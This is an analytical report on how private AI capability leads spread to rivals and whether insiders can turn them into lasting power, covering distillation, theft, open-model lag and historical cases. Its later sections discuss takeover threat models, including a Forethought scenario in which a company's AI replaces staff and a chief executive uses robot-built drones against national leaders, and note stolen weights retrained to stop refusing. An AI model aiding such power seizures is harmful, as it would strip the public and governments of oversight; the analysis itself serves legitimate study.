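A company can use its own foreknowledge in politics with few legal restrictions. The Information reported in August 2024 that OpenAI had demonstrated the model that became o1 to US national security officials that summer. OpenAI released o1 in September. In January 2025 Axios reported that Altman had scheduled a closed briefing for government officials on 30 January about much more capable AI agents. OpenAI launched its research agent, Deep Research, three days after that date. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, it said it had been discussing the model's hacking abilities with US officials.

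A company that knows what its next model can do has an advantage in lobbying over legislation and in competing for government contracts. Suppose a bill would impose duties on any model that scores above a threshold on a certain test. The company knows whether its next model will do so, and can press for a higher threshold or a later starting date while legislators still think the question is hypothetical. When it competes for a government contract, it can steer officials towards requirements that only its unreleased model will meet. I have found no documented case of either, and both would be hard to detect because lobbyists routinely ask for thresholds and dates that suit their clients.

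Foreknowledge also affects public debate. If a company says that very capable AI is a year away, outsiders can't tell whether the company is describing test results or promoting its shares. Employees who want to warn the public face the same problem, because the evidence that would convince people is confidential. Buck worries that if AI progress speeds up, the public may have a say only after companies and governments have made irreversible decisions.

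The case for these briefings is that governments would otherwise know even less. Ministries can't prepare hospitals or banks for a new kind of cyberattack if they learn about it from a product launch. Some governments also test models before release under formal arrangements, but officials can learn what a company plans to build next year only from the company itself. The STOCK Act of 2012 bars members of Congress and federal officials who hear such secrets from trading on them.

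The case for briefing officials early is strong, and a company that told them nothing would deserve more criticism than one that did brief them. But the company chooses whom to brief and what to leave out. It has good reason to show officials an impressive demonstration shortly before they vote on funding or regulation, and much less reason to mention a failed safeguard. Officials who hear from only one developer also have little to compare its account with, whereas a rival could at least tell them whether the claims sound plausible.

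## How do unreleased techniques reach rivals, and how fast?

A private technique is worth much less once a rival can do the same. In two well-documented cases, OpenAI's reasoning models and Claude Mythos Preview, the first rival caught up within about five months of the public announcement. Neither rival appears to have needed a stolen model.

Techniques can reach a rival by several routes, and some carry far more than others.

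| Route | What a rival gets | Works before release? |
|---|---|---|
| Leaks and press reports | Often only that something works | Yes |
| Staff moves | Know-how, including what failed | Yes |
| Theft | Documents, code, designs or model weights | Yes |
| Copying a model's outputs | Some of its abilities, but not the training method | Only if the rival can query the model |
| Independent discovery | The technique, or another that does the same job | Yes |

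### From Q* to DeepSeek R1

On 22 November 2023 Reuters reported that OpenAI staff had written to the board about Q*, a project whose model could solve school-level mathematics problems. Rivals learned that OpenAI had made progress on reasoning, but not how it had done so. In July 2024 Reuters reported that the project was now called Strawberry. One source compared it to the Self-Taught Reasoner, a method from Stanford in which a model writes out its reasoning and then trains on the attempts that reached the right answer. The comparison was a useful clue, but the method had been public since 2022.

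OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024. It confirmed that it had used reinforcement learning to train the model to reason at length, and that results kept improving with more training and more time to reason. It hid the raw reasoning from customers, partly for competitive reasons. The Chinese developer DeepSeek previewed its own reasoning model 69 days after OpenAI's release. On 20 January 2025, 130 days after o1-preview, DeepSeek released R1 with its weights and a paper explaining the method. On the 2024 AIME, a hard American school mathematics contest, R1 scored 79.8% and the December version of o1 scored 79.2%.

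DeepSeek's method was simple. The model attempts a problem several times, a program checks the answers, and training strengthens the attempts that did better than the rest of the group. The training signal for an attempt with reward *r* is:

A = (r − the group's mean reward) ÷ the standard deviation of the group's rewards

If 4 of 16 attempts are right, and a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives each right attempt +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The calculation doesn't require examples of another company's reasoning.

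DeepSeek had published this formula in February 2024, seven months before o1-preview came out. Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, published a similar reasoning model on the same day as R1. These dates suggest that developers mostly discovered the approach independently, and that o1 showed them it deserved a lot of computing power. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence of DeepSeek training on its models' outputs. DeepSeek later denied doing so deliberately but acknowledged that web pages in its training data contained text from OpenAI's models. Such text may have improved DeepSeek's base model, but DeepSeek could not simply copy o1's raw reasoning, which was hidden.

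The press reports alone seem to have done little to help rivals. The Q* story appeared 14 months before R1, and no competitor released a comparable model until after o1. DeepSeek's R1 matched o1, OpenAI's released model, but by then OpenAI had announced a stronger one, o3, which customers didn't get until April 2025.

### People who change employers

An employee who leaves can take detailed knowledge of how a technique works in practice. Someone who has trained a reasoning model knows which ideas failed, which settings matter and roughly how much computing power to budget.

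Meta recruited hardest in 2025. In a memo on 30 June, its chief executive listed eleven recruits to a new superintelligence lab, most of them from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. He credited one of them, Trapit Bansal, with helping to create OpenAI's o-series models, which began with o1. Sam Altman said that month that Meta had offered some OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million.

Meta's models then improved relative to its rivals'. Llama 4 Maverick, which Meta released in April 2025, scored seven points below OpenAI's o1 in October 2025 figures from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Muse Spark, which Meta released just over nine months after the memo, scored 2.6 points below GPT-5.4 Pro in Epoch AI's later data. Meta was also spending enormous sums on computing power, so the improvement can't all be credited to the recruits.

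In January 2026 two co-founders of Thinking Machines Lab, a start-up led by OpenAI's former technology chief, returned to OpenAI with a colleague. California courts generally refuse to enforce agreements not to work for a competitor, so researchers there can join a rival almost immediately, provided they take no documents. Britain is stricter, and Business Insider reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had kept some staff there from joining rivals for up to a year. By Buck's estimate, much of what they knew would be out of date by then.

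### Theft

In the clearest criminal case, Google engineer Linwei Ding copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential documents to a personal account between May 2022 and April 2023, according to the US Justice Department. The documents described Google's AI chips and the software that joins thousands of them into a supercomputer. Ding was also working with two Chinese technology companies, one of which he had founded. Prosecutors charged him in March 2024, and a San Francisco jury convicted him in January 2026 of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. Documents like these could save a competitor a lot of design work, but the competitor would still have to make the chips.

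Outsiders may not hear of a theft for a long time. In 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details of its technology, but the public didn't learn of it until the New York Times reported it in July 2024. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay on security at AI companies, lists this case and several at Anthropic. In March 2026 a misconfigured website revealed information about Mythos Preview before Anthropic meant to announce it, and later that month Anthropic accidentally exposed the source code of Claude Code. In April unauthorised users reached Mythos Preview itself through a contractor's access.

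Those users could query the model, but someone who stole its weights could run it indefinitely, train it to stop refusing requests and build on it. The essay rates the security of frontier developers at about level 3 on a five-level scale from the research organisation RAND. Security at that level should stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees, but not a well-resourced state. No theft of weights from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind appears to have been publicly reported. Meta lost control of its first LLaMA model in 2023, when somebody posted the weights online about a week after the company began sharing them with approved researchers.

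### Copying a model's answers

A rival can start copying a model, a process called distillation, once it can send the model questions. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million of them. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. These figures come from Anthropic, which made the accusation but could also see the traffic.

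A rival that trains its model on another model's answers can copy only what those answers reveal. This may explain an odd result in July 2026, when Moonshot released Kimi K3.

*Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* reported that open models were closer to the state of the art than at any time since 2024. But K3 was weak at hacking. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint British and American government evaluation, tested it on 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. K3 never used one to gain full control of the target, while the best models did so with 20 on average.

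The US science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of training K3 on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* points out that K3's weak hacking results fit the accusation. Fable's filters passed hacking requests to an older model, so anyone copying Fable through its outputs would have picked up little of its hacking skill. But Moonshot may instead have trained K3 less on hacking. Fable had also been on sale for only about 18 days before K3 came out, which left little time to copy it.

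### How far open models trail closed ones

Epoch AI publishes the most useful regular measure of the lag. It compares closed models, which customers can use only through the developer, with open-weight models, which anyone can download. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* puts both on one scale. The method assumes that a model's expected score on a test depends on the model's capability C, the test's difficulty D, and how sharply scores rise with capability, *a*:

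Expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A computer estimates all these numbers together, so two models can be compared even if they were never given the same test. The scale fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 points and GPT-5 at 150.

In October 2025 Epoch AI found that open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by an average of three months, or about seven points, since January 2023. For January to May 2026, it put the lag at four months and eight points. To measure the lag in months, Epoch AI takes the best open-weight model on each day and finds the most recent date when the best closed model was not significantly better.

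That rule favors open models, because it counts one as having plausibly caught up if it wins in at least 5% of estimates made from random resamples of the test results. If Epoch AI instead requires a strictly higher score, the lag grows to six months. For example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 when it came out on 20 April 2026, below the 153.5 that Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored five months earlier.

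Open-weight models' lag in hacking is similar or somewhat longer. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put it at four to seven months in July, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that by October the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's separate index of hacking ability was six to seven months behind.

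All these figures understate how far open models trail the best unreleased ones. The index leaves out models without enough public test results, which excludes most unreleased models. Open-weight models also tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, perhaps because their developers tune them to the public ones. If open models are four months behind the best closed model on sale, and that model is 105 days behind the best one in-house, the full lag is about seven and a half months. The lag between the in-house model and the one on sale shrinks almost to nothing just after a release like that of Fable 5.

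The measure also provides little information about rivals with closed models. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra shared first place on the index, with Google's Gemini 4 Argon close behind. Those companies' unreleased models may be just as close or much further apart.

### How long Mythos Preview stayed ahead

Since Mythos Preview stood out mainly for hacking, the fairest test is when rivals could hack as well.

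| Rival model | Release | Days after Mythos announcement | Hacking ability compared with Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 23 April 2026 | 16 | Close to an early version, well behind the April one |
| Kimi K3 | 16 July 2026 | 100 | Behind |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | 149 | Almost certainly ahead |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | October 2026 | 177–207 | Probably level or ahead |

Comparisons between GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview caused some confusion because testers had used two versions of Mythos Preview. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found that GPT-5.5 was very close to the early version. But the version that Glasswing partners received in April was about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, with a 90% interval of three to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead of that trend. Most of the tests behind this result measure how well models write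 attacks for known flaws, not how well they find new ones.

OpenAI therefore caught up between late April and early September. By 12 August, four publicly released closed models had completed The Last Ones. The best succeeded in seven of ten attempts, compared with three of ten for Mythos Preview in April. UK AISI and CAISI do not name the four models in their text, and some may be Anthropic's. GPT-6 Astra's results on the harder Zero Energy range leave little doubt that OpenAI had caught up by early September. OpenAI was already running experiments on Astra-class models by 20 July, so it may have caught up internally after about three and a half months.

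Open-weight models took longer. Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones once in ten attempts and reached step 17 of 32 on average, five steps fewer than Mythos Preview averaged in April. Its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, came out in October, and Moonshot released the weights in November. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that K3.1 Pro and Mythos 5 performed about equally well on three new ranges. Anthropic rates Mythos 5 modestly above Mythos Preview at hacking, so K3.1 Pro probably matched Mythos Preview too.

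On 2 June, Anthropic forecast that many other companies would catch up in six to 12 months, or between December 2026 and June 2027. OpenAI caught up about three months after the forecast and Moonshot after four to five. Google had matched Fable 5.1 on the general index by late October. The first rivals were therefore faster than Anthropic forecast, though three companies are not "many". The security executive Alex Stamos came closer in April, when he told Platformer that open-weight models were about six months away (*Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*).

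No open-weight model seems to have matched Mythos until October at the earliest. Uren (2026) was therefore premature to argue in June, in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, that limiting access to it had become pointless, because defenders could use the months in between to fix software.

No public evidence suggests that OpenAI or Moonshot caught up by copying Mythos Preview, which only selected organisations could use. They more likely caught up through their own work, since all these companies were training larger models and rewarding them for solving problems.

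### What could slow diffusion

A lab can hide the details of a technique more easily than the fact that it works. OpenAI hid o1's reasoning, but a rival still matched the model in 130 days. If a lab kept a technique from most of its staff, fewer people could sell or leak it, but colleagues who didn't know about it couldn't build on it.

Computing power is a stronger barrier for some techniques than for others. DeepSeek put the cost of R1's reasoning training at $294,000, on top of about $5.6 million for the base model, excluding earlier experiments, which many companies could afford. A technique that pays off only in the largest training runs would spread more slowly, because few rivals could use it even if they knew exactly how it worked. About 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart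 (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*.

Automated research could almost completely stop techniques from reaching rivals through staff who change jobs. If AI agents make the discoveries, fewer people will understand them well enough to take them to a competitor, and competitors can't hire the agents away. But the agents' findings would still be in the company's files, and their skills in its model weights. Theft would then become more valuable, because a single break-in could give a rival what it once had to hire a whole team to learn.

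### What could speed it up

Publication can spread a technique in days. Four days after DeepSeek released R1, researchers at Berkeley reported reproducing its central effect in a small model playing a number game, for about $30 of computing. A company that keeps its own method secret cannot stop a competitor from publishing an equivalent.

AI also helps rivals work out unreleased techniques from less information. Bogaart and colleagues describe a controlled test in which GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, analysed security fixes for Firefox that had not yet reached users. It identified the flaws they fixed and built working attacks on six versions of the browser, for about $1,000 each. A similar agent could analyse a competitor's published papers, product behaviour or leaked code.

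Even a rumour can be enough for a rival to rediscover a result if the answer is easy to check. OpenAI had its Navier–Stokes proof within days of hearing a rumour, whereas DeepSeek's R1 came 14 months after the reports about OpenAI's Q*. Training techniques are harder to rediscover from a rumour because a rival may have to pay for a large training run to test its guess.

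## What stands between a private AI edge and real-world power?

A private lead in AI brings lasting power only if its holder can turn it into something that outlasts the lead, such as money, a signed contract, a new law or a working factory. Rivals matched both OpenAI's o1 and Claude Mythos Preview within about five months of their announcement, so the holder has little time to do this.

Suppose an insider has a four-month lead and a plan that needs one month of AI work, followed by nine months of permits, construction or votes. For the last six of those ten months, opponents have a model as good as the insider's and can use it to copy the plan, look for its weak points or organise against it. A better model would hardly help the insider, because even if it did the month's work in an afternoon, the remaining steps would still take nine months.

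The head start still has value. A rival that copies the plan as soon as it has an equal model will finish in month 14, four months after the insider. If there is only one prize, such as a single government contract, a four-month lead may be enough to win it. The timing matters most when others want to stop the plan, not just copy it.

### When AI speeds up only part of the work

Computer scientists know the general rule as Amdahl's law. If AI makes a share *p* of the work *s* times as fast, the whole goes faster by a factor of:

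1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If AI speeds up 60% of the work tenfold, the whole project goes 1 / (0.4 + 0.06), or about 2.2, times as fast. Even a perfect model could not raise that factor above 1 / 0.4, or 2.5, because the other 40% of the work takes as long as before. The table applies the formula to a plan that would take ten months without AI.

| Share of the work that AI speeds up | Length of the plan if that share goes ten times as fast | Length if that share takes no time at all |
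|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.1 months | 9 months |
| 60% | 4.6 months | 4 months |
| 95% | 1.5 months | 0.5 months |

To fit a ten-month plan into a four-month lead, an insider would need a tenfold speed-up on at least two-thirds of the work.

The formula assumes that the steps follow one another and that the slow ones stay slow. In practice, a company can do some steps in parallel, and AI might remove a slow step. Much of the disagreement over how much power a lead can bring is about how large *p* can get.

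### Where the time goes

Eight things commonly slow a plan down. The table gives a rough judgement of each, since nobody has measured most of them.

| Bottleneck | Does better AI loosen it? | What largely avoids it |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Partly, through more efficient code and chips | Plans that need only a few agents, such as advice to one executive |
| Money | Yes, though earning it takes time | Hacking and small software projects |
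| Physical production | Design gets much faster, building much less so | Software, finance and cyber operations |
| Data and experiments | Partly, where simulation can replace a test | Work that a computer can check, such as code |
| Law and licences | Paperwork gets faster, official decisions hardly at all | Most software, and crime |
| Other people's cooperation | Yes, where AI can do their jobs | Trading, hacking and other work for small teams |
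| Public trust | Very little | Anything done in secret |
| Risk of being noticed | Fewer people need to know, but those watching have AI too | Private advice, quiet spying |

Physical production is the barrier with the best data. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) estimates that a new robot factory takes six to nine months to build in China if money is no object, and two years or more in most Western countries. Converting an existing American car plant takes six to ten months. A company that broke ground on a factory on the first day of a four-month lead would still be building it when the lead ended. Components also limit production. The world made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025, and today's supply of precision gearboxes would support only about 500,000 a year.

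Arms are usually slow to make, but drones are an important exception. Production of the small attack drones used in Ukraine began in artisan workshops and grew to more than two million a year. However, a private group would struggle to order parts for that many drones without being questioned.

Denain and Rivière assume that people run the factories, and they mostly leave out robots that build more robots. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) calculates from data on US industry that an economy in which AI and robots do all the work could double its output roughly every year. He defends a similar figure, even under heavy regulation, in the Forethought interview *How fast is post-AGI growth*. At that rate, output grows by about 26% in four months (2^(4/12) ≈ 1.26), so a company four months ahead of its rivals on the same curve would have only about a quarter more factories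 than they did.

Computing power also depends on construction. Goldman Sachs counts 319,000 new construction jobs building data centres (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Goldman crunches the layoff math*). Better AI can get more work out of the chips a company already has, but a company that wants much more computing power has to wait for builders and chipmakers.

Experiments can take longer than construction. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) note in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials still take years. They argue that this is a reason to redesign drug testing, perhaps with more computer simulation. A company with a short lead could file for a patent on a promising drug long before the trials finished. The patent would outlast the lead by many years, so the law can sometimes preserve an advantage as well as delay it.

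Votes and licences are harder to speed up. A model can draft a permit application in minutes, but the agency still has to hold its hearings, and the queue may grow if every applicant drafts faster. Public trust takes even longer to build, because people judge a company largely on its record. But officials can act quickly once they notice something they dislike, as they did with the export controls on Fable 5.

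Software, finance and cyber operations face the fewest of these obstacles. An agent can write a program, place a trade or break into a network without building a factory or winning a vote. GPT-6.2 Astra usually took less than a day on the UK government's hardest test network, so an attack on a defended network could easily fit within a four-month lead even if it took many times longer.

Some of the insider's gains last longer than others. Trading profits and stolen secrets can last for years. Control of a hacked network lasts until the defenders find the intruder, and a new program keeps its value until somebody writes a better one. Control of a country requires the cooperation of soldiers, officials and workers, which hacking alone does not secure.

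### The case for slow diffusion

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have made the best-known case that obstacles like these will slow AI almost everywhere. Their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*, distinguishes between the invention of new AI methods, the development of products that use them, and the adoption of those products by people and organisations. They expect the economic transformation to take decades because each stage has its own speed limit. They also class electricity as a normal technology, so "normal" does not mean minor.

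Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, add that many of the limits on AI's power lie outside the AI system, so a model can't remove them by improving its own design. Air traffic control, for example, still relies on technology from the middle of the 20th century, although the downsides of not modernising it are plain. They also warn against confusing access with use. Almost a year after ChatGPT got its first "thinking" models, fewer than 1% of its users used one on any given day.

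By this argument, early access gives insiders a head start only on the fast part of the process. If a hospital needs five years to reorganise around a new model, a company that had the model four months earlier gains very little power over hospitals.

Business surveys mostly support this picture. Tabarrok (2026) reports in *AI and Employment* that 3.7% of US businesses told the Census Bureau in September 2023 that they had recently used AI to produce goods or services. The share was about 10% by late 2025, then rose to about 18% when the Bureau broadened the question to cover use in any part of the business. By December 2026 it was about a quarter, according to Lichtenberg.

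Use is also often shallow. In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. In their sample, 69% of firms used AI, but the executives used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. Nine in ten reported no effect on their firm's employment or productivity over the previous three years. In *The companies getting the most from AI are rethinking how work gets done*, Estrada (2026) cites a McKinsey finding that only 37% of companies had seen AI affect their profits.

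Some of this evidence is already old by AI standards. Yotzov and colleagues published their survey in February, before any outsider could use a Mythos-class model. Large companies are also adopting AI faster than the averages suggest. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026) found that 40% of survey respondents from large organisations were scaling up their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The figure for smaller organisations stayed at 22%.

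Narayanan and Kapoor also predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting world events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Outsiders can check both predictions. The forecasting prediction has held so far, since the best humans and bots are roughly level. The persuasion prediction looks more doubtful after Claude outdid professional canvassers at raising money for charity, though giving away part of a £1 bonus is a very mild case of acting against one's interests.

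### Why a developer is not an ordinary firm

Slow adoption by ordinary firms is a poor guide to what an AI developer can do for itself. A hospital that wants to use a new model must choose a supplier, check the privacy rules, retrain its staff and connect the model to old software. A developer already has the model, the people who built it and full control of the code the model will work on. Its main product is software, which AI handles unusually well. More than 60% of computing and publishing firms use AI, well over twice the share for all US businesses.

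Developers' own use is far ahead even of that. Dean Ball writes in *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* (2026) that the leading American companies have begun to automate large parts of their research and engineering. He expects each company's effective workforce to grow from thousands to hundreds of thousands within a year or two, nearly all of it AI. That is a forecast, but by September OpenAI's agents were already running for more hours than its researchers worked. Narayanan (2026) acknowledges in *What will be left for us to work on?* that software engineers and AI researchers have had to adapt before everyone else.

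An average over all firms is also the wrong measure for some kinds of power. A technology has to reach most businesses to transform an economy, but breaking into a bank takes only one team that knows how to use it. Kapoor and Narayanan accept this in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention* (2026), where they write that an attacker can cause harm without "the slow process of organizational adoption". They have outside criminals in mind, but the same is true of an insider.

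They propose strengthening society's defences, for example by paying people to report software flaws and helping hospitals and schools test their own systems. They think restricting models gains only a little time, because publicly available AI is at most a few months behind the frontier. If that is right, insiders' advantage would also be brief. But a few months can be long enough for a cyberattack, and hospitals and schools that haven't yet improved their defences would be exposed throughout.

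The developer's speed advantage is mostly limited to work inside the company. It can have agents rewrite its training code overnight, but it can't make an army, a court or a customer adopt anything that quickly. In the formula, *p* may be high for the company's internal research but low for almost everything that research is supposed to achieve outside it.

Recursive self-improvement could change this. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if a company achieves it, but they don't think anyone is close. In the first of a series of tests run by Kapoor and colleagues, expert reviewers clearly rejected the research papers that frontier agents produced. Nathan Lambert argues in *Lossy self-improvement* that AI is improving itself but that this won't lead to a sudden takeoff. METR's finding of faster progress at Anthropic and the mathematical proofs by unreleased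 models are evidence on the other side. None of this evidence settles how fast AI will get better at slow, open-ended work, which matters most for power outside the laboratory.

### Replacing the people who might refuse

Many of the steps between a private AI edge and real-world power are slow because they depend on people who can delay, bargain or refuse. Even dictators need soldiers, civil servants and a working population. Davidson and his colleagues at Forethought argue that if AI can do these people's jobs, a leader no longer needs their consent, so the steps don't have to stay slow.

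In the AXRP interview, Davidson describes a military government in Ghana that became so unpopular that it eventually handed power back, because the country couldn't function without the cooperation of the rest of society. He thinks a regime with sufficiently powerful AI might have replaced the people who refused to cooperate.

The same reasoning applies to weapons. Building a private army today takes many people and a long time, so somebody notices and stops it. Forethought describes a company whose AI first replaces its own employees and then, within months, invents technology that would otherwise have taken years to develop. The company earns enough money to build factories and general-purpose robots. When the government tries to break it up, the chief executive has the robots make a swarm of small drones and uses the drones against the country's leaders. In this scenario, AI has removed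 almost every bottleneck in the table, and *p* is close to 1.

The argument is sound but incomplete, because replacing people also takes time. Somebody has to build the robots, and an army or a ministry has to buy them and trust them with the work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect this kind of diffusion to be slow. Forethought replies that military competition will push governments to adopt AI quickly. Competition may do that, but public adoption also gives legislators, officers and rival suppliers a chance to object.

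A secret build-up needs no one's approval, but it is limited by the supply of factories and parts. A company could get round those limits only if its AI were far better than people at running industry, or if it already owned a large industrial base for ordinary commercial reasons. The second possibility is more worrying because nobody would find the factories suspicious.

Davidson also sees serious obstacles for a company. Its general-purpose model probably wouldn't control a country's weapons directly. It would have to help design hundreds of specialised systems and keep secret control of all of them, while contractors and military security staff checked the designs. He knows of no weapons manufacturer that has tried to seize power with its own products. One reason is that weapons have needed soldiers to operate them, and another is that armies buy from several companies. Autonomous weapons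 would need fewer soldiers, and buying from several companies would no longer offer protection if one AI developer's models designed most of the equipment.

Both sides could therefore be right about different periods. Narayanan and Kapoor's account fits 2026 well, when a company with a better model still needs other people for nearly everything physical or official. Forethought describes what could happen after AI has taken over much of that work. The danger would grow during the transition, because each job handed to AI would leave one fewer person who could refuse to cooperate.

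### The commercial pull towards release

Keeping a model private also costs money, because customers help pay for the enormous computing power that frontier developers need. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), attributes the boom in data-centre investment to current and expected demand for AI services. Investors who finance a data centre on that basis want to see paying customers, so a developer that stopped selling its best models could find it harder to get the chips for its next one.

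Suppose releasing a model would add $2 billion a month to a company's profits. Holding it back for four months would cost $8 billion, plus the value of any customers who left for a competitor. Secrecy would be profitable only if private use of the model were worth more than that.

A developer might sometimes gain more by keeping its best model private than by selling access to it. A chip that runs an agent for the company's own researchers can't serve a customer at the same time, so the company has to decide which use is worth more. If the agent brings the next model forward by several weeks, the internal use may be worth more. The developer can also earn revenue from a slightly weaker model, as Anthropic did when it sold Fable 5 while its staff used Model 2. Developers therefore have a commercial incentive to release a model good enough to keep customers, which need not be the best one they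 have.

Releasing a model can also give its developer power. In McKinsey's survey, 32% of respondents said their organisations had decided not to buy at least one software product or feature because they could build it themselves with AI coding tools. Some of the money that used to go to software companies presumably now goes to the developers of those tools. A developer that kept its best coding model to itself would risk losing that business to a competitor selling a slightly worse one.

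## What do earlier cases of secret technology and early information show?

Governments and traders held private leads in technology or information long before AI companies did, and historians can now date many of them. Most of the technological leads described below lasted for years, while customers waited 105 days for a Mythos-class model. Several of these longer leads still brought their holders very little.

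| Case | Length of the lead | What the holder gained | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| US atomic monopoly | 4 years and 6 weeks, 1945–1949 | Few concessions, perhaps some deterrence | Soviet test |
| British reading of Enigma | About 5 years, with gaps | Steady intelligence on German forces | Germany's defeat |
| Public-key encryption at GCHQ | 6 years for the idea, 3 years and 4 months for the main method | Almost nothing | Academics published the same ideas |
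| Differential cryptanalysis at IBM and the NSA | About 16 years | A stronger national cipher, perhaps secret codebreaking | Academics rediscovered it |
| EternalBlue at the NSA | About 5 years | A great deal of foreign intelligence | Theft and a patch |
| Early access to a consumer-sentiment index | 2 seconds per release, 2007–2013 | Small profits for about a dozen traders | Pressure from New York's attorney general |
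| Medallion fund | More than 30 years | Over $100 billion in trading profits | No known end |
| Company insiders' legal share purchases | Days to months per trade | About 6% a year above the expected return | The news comes out |

### The atomic monopoly

The United States tested the first atomic bomb on 16 July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its own on 29 August 1949. In the summer of 1949 the CIA still thought mid-1953 the most likely date for a Soviet bomb. The test surprised even the forecasters who had basically got the timing right, according to Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?*

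The historian Turchetti describes how American officials tried to use the bomb and its secrets as a diplomatic tool. This may have worked for a few weeks. Gill's *Cold War Origins*, a review of Gar Alperovitz's history of 1945, describes a brief Soviet willingness to yield that summer. It ended in September, when the foreign ministers met in London and could not agree on Romania and Bulgaria. The historians Campbell Craig and Sergey Radchenko doubt even this brief success. They argue that Stalin first reacted to Hiroshima by hardening his policy, according to Times Higher Education's *The Atomic Bomb and the Origins of the Cold War*. In June 1948, while the United States was still the only country with the bomb, Stalin blockaded West Berlin.

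The bomb gained the United States so little partly because the country had few of them, about nine in mid-1946 and 13 a year later. The threat was also far out of proportion to the demands, so Stalin had little reason to believe that President Truman would destroy Moscow over an election in Bulgaria. Stalin may also have feared that giving way once would invite more demands.

The U.S. nuclear monopoly may have deterred a Soviet attack on Western Europe, though nobody knows whether Stalin would have attacked without it. *The End of the U.S. Nuclear Monopoly* (Warren and Siracusa, 2021) says that all Western military strategies against Soviet aggression relied on the monopoly.

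American leaders knew early that they would lose their atomic lead. In November 1945 they joined Britain and Canada in declaring that no country could keep a monopoly of atomic power, as Brown recounts. The next year they tried to trade their lead for a lasting agreement on international control of atomic energy, but the Soviet Union rejected the terms and an arms race followed (U.S. Congress, *The Baruch Plan*).

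### Secrets that use can expose

Enigma was the cipher machine that protected German military messages. Polish mathematicians first broke it in December 1932 and gave their methods to Britain and France in July 1939. British codebreakers at Bletchley Park read German air force messages regularly from the spring of 1940 and naval ones from 1941.

Whenever the British acted on a decoded message, they risked revealing that they could read German messages, and the Germans could then have changed the Enigma machine. When the U-boat fleet added a fourth rotor to its machines in February 1942, Bletchley could not read most of the fleet's messages for about ten months. To protect the secret, the British limited who saw the decoded messages and sent aircraft to "discover" ships whose positions they already knew. In June 1941 the Admiralty left two German supply ships off a list of targets so that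 the Germans wouldn't lose the whole group at once and grow suspicious, but other British warships came across both by chance. The German navy investigated its losses more than once and concluded each time that Enigma was safe.

Harry Hinsley, who worked at Bletchley and later wrote the official history, thought its work had shortened the war by at least two years. His estimate depends on a judgement about how the war would have gone without that work. Hannigan (2016) warns in *Front doors and strong locks*, a speech he gave as director of GCHQ, that the benefits were far less clear at the time. The value of the intelligence also depended on commanders having ships and aircraft ready to act on it.

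The NSA faced the same problem with EternalBlue, its tool for exploiting a flaw in Windows. The agency reportedly used it for five years, and a former official called the resulting intelligence "unreal", according to IBTimes UK's *Did the NSA know it was hacked?* Another former employee said that an enemy who turned the tool on the United States could have endangered the whole Defense Department. Some of the agency's staff had wanted to tell Microsoft about the flaw.

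The NSA warned Microsoft only after learning that a group called the Shadow Brokers had the tool. According to Goodin's *Fearing Shadow Brokers Leak NSA Reported Critical Flaw To Microsoft*, Microsoft issued a patch in March 2017, the group published the code a month later, and criminals used a modified version in the WannaCry attack a month after that. WannaCry infected more than 300,000 computers, according to SC Magazine's *Global outcry following NSA's handling of hacking tool which led to WannaCry*. Axios' *NSA's rogue hacking tool sparks debate* (2019) notes that the patch would have blocked this line of attack. Many organisations hadn't installed it.

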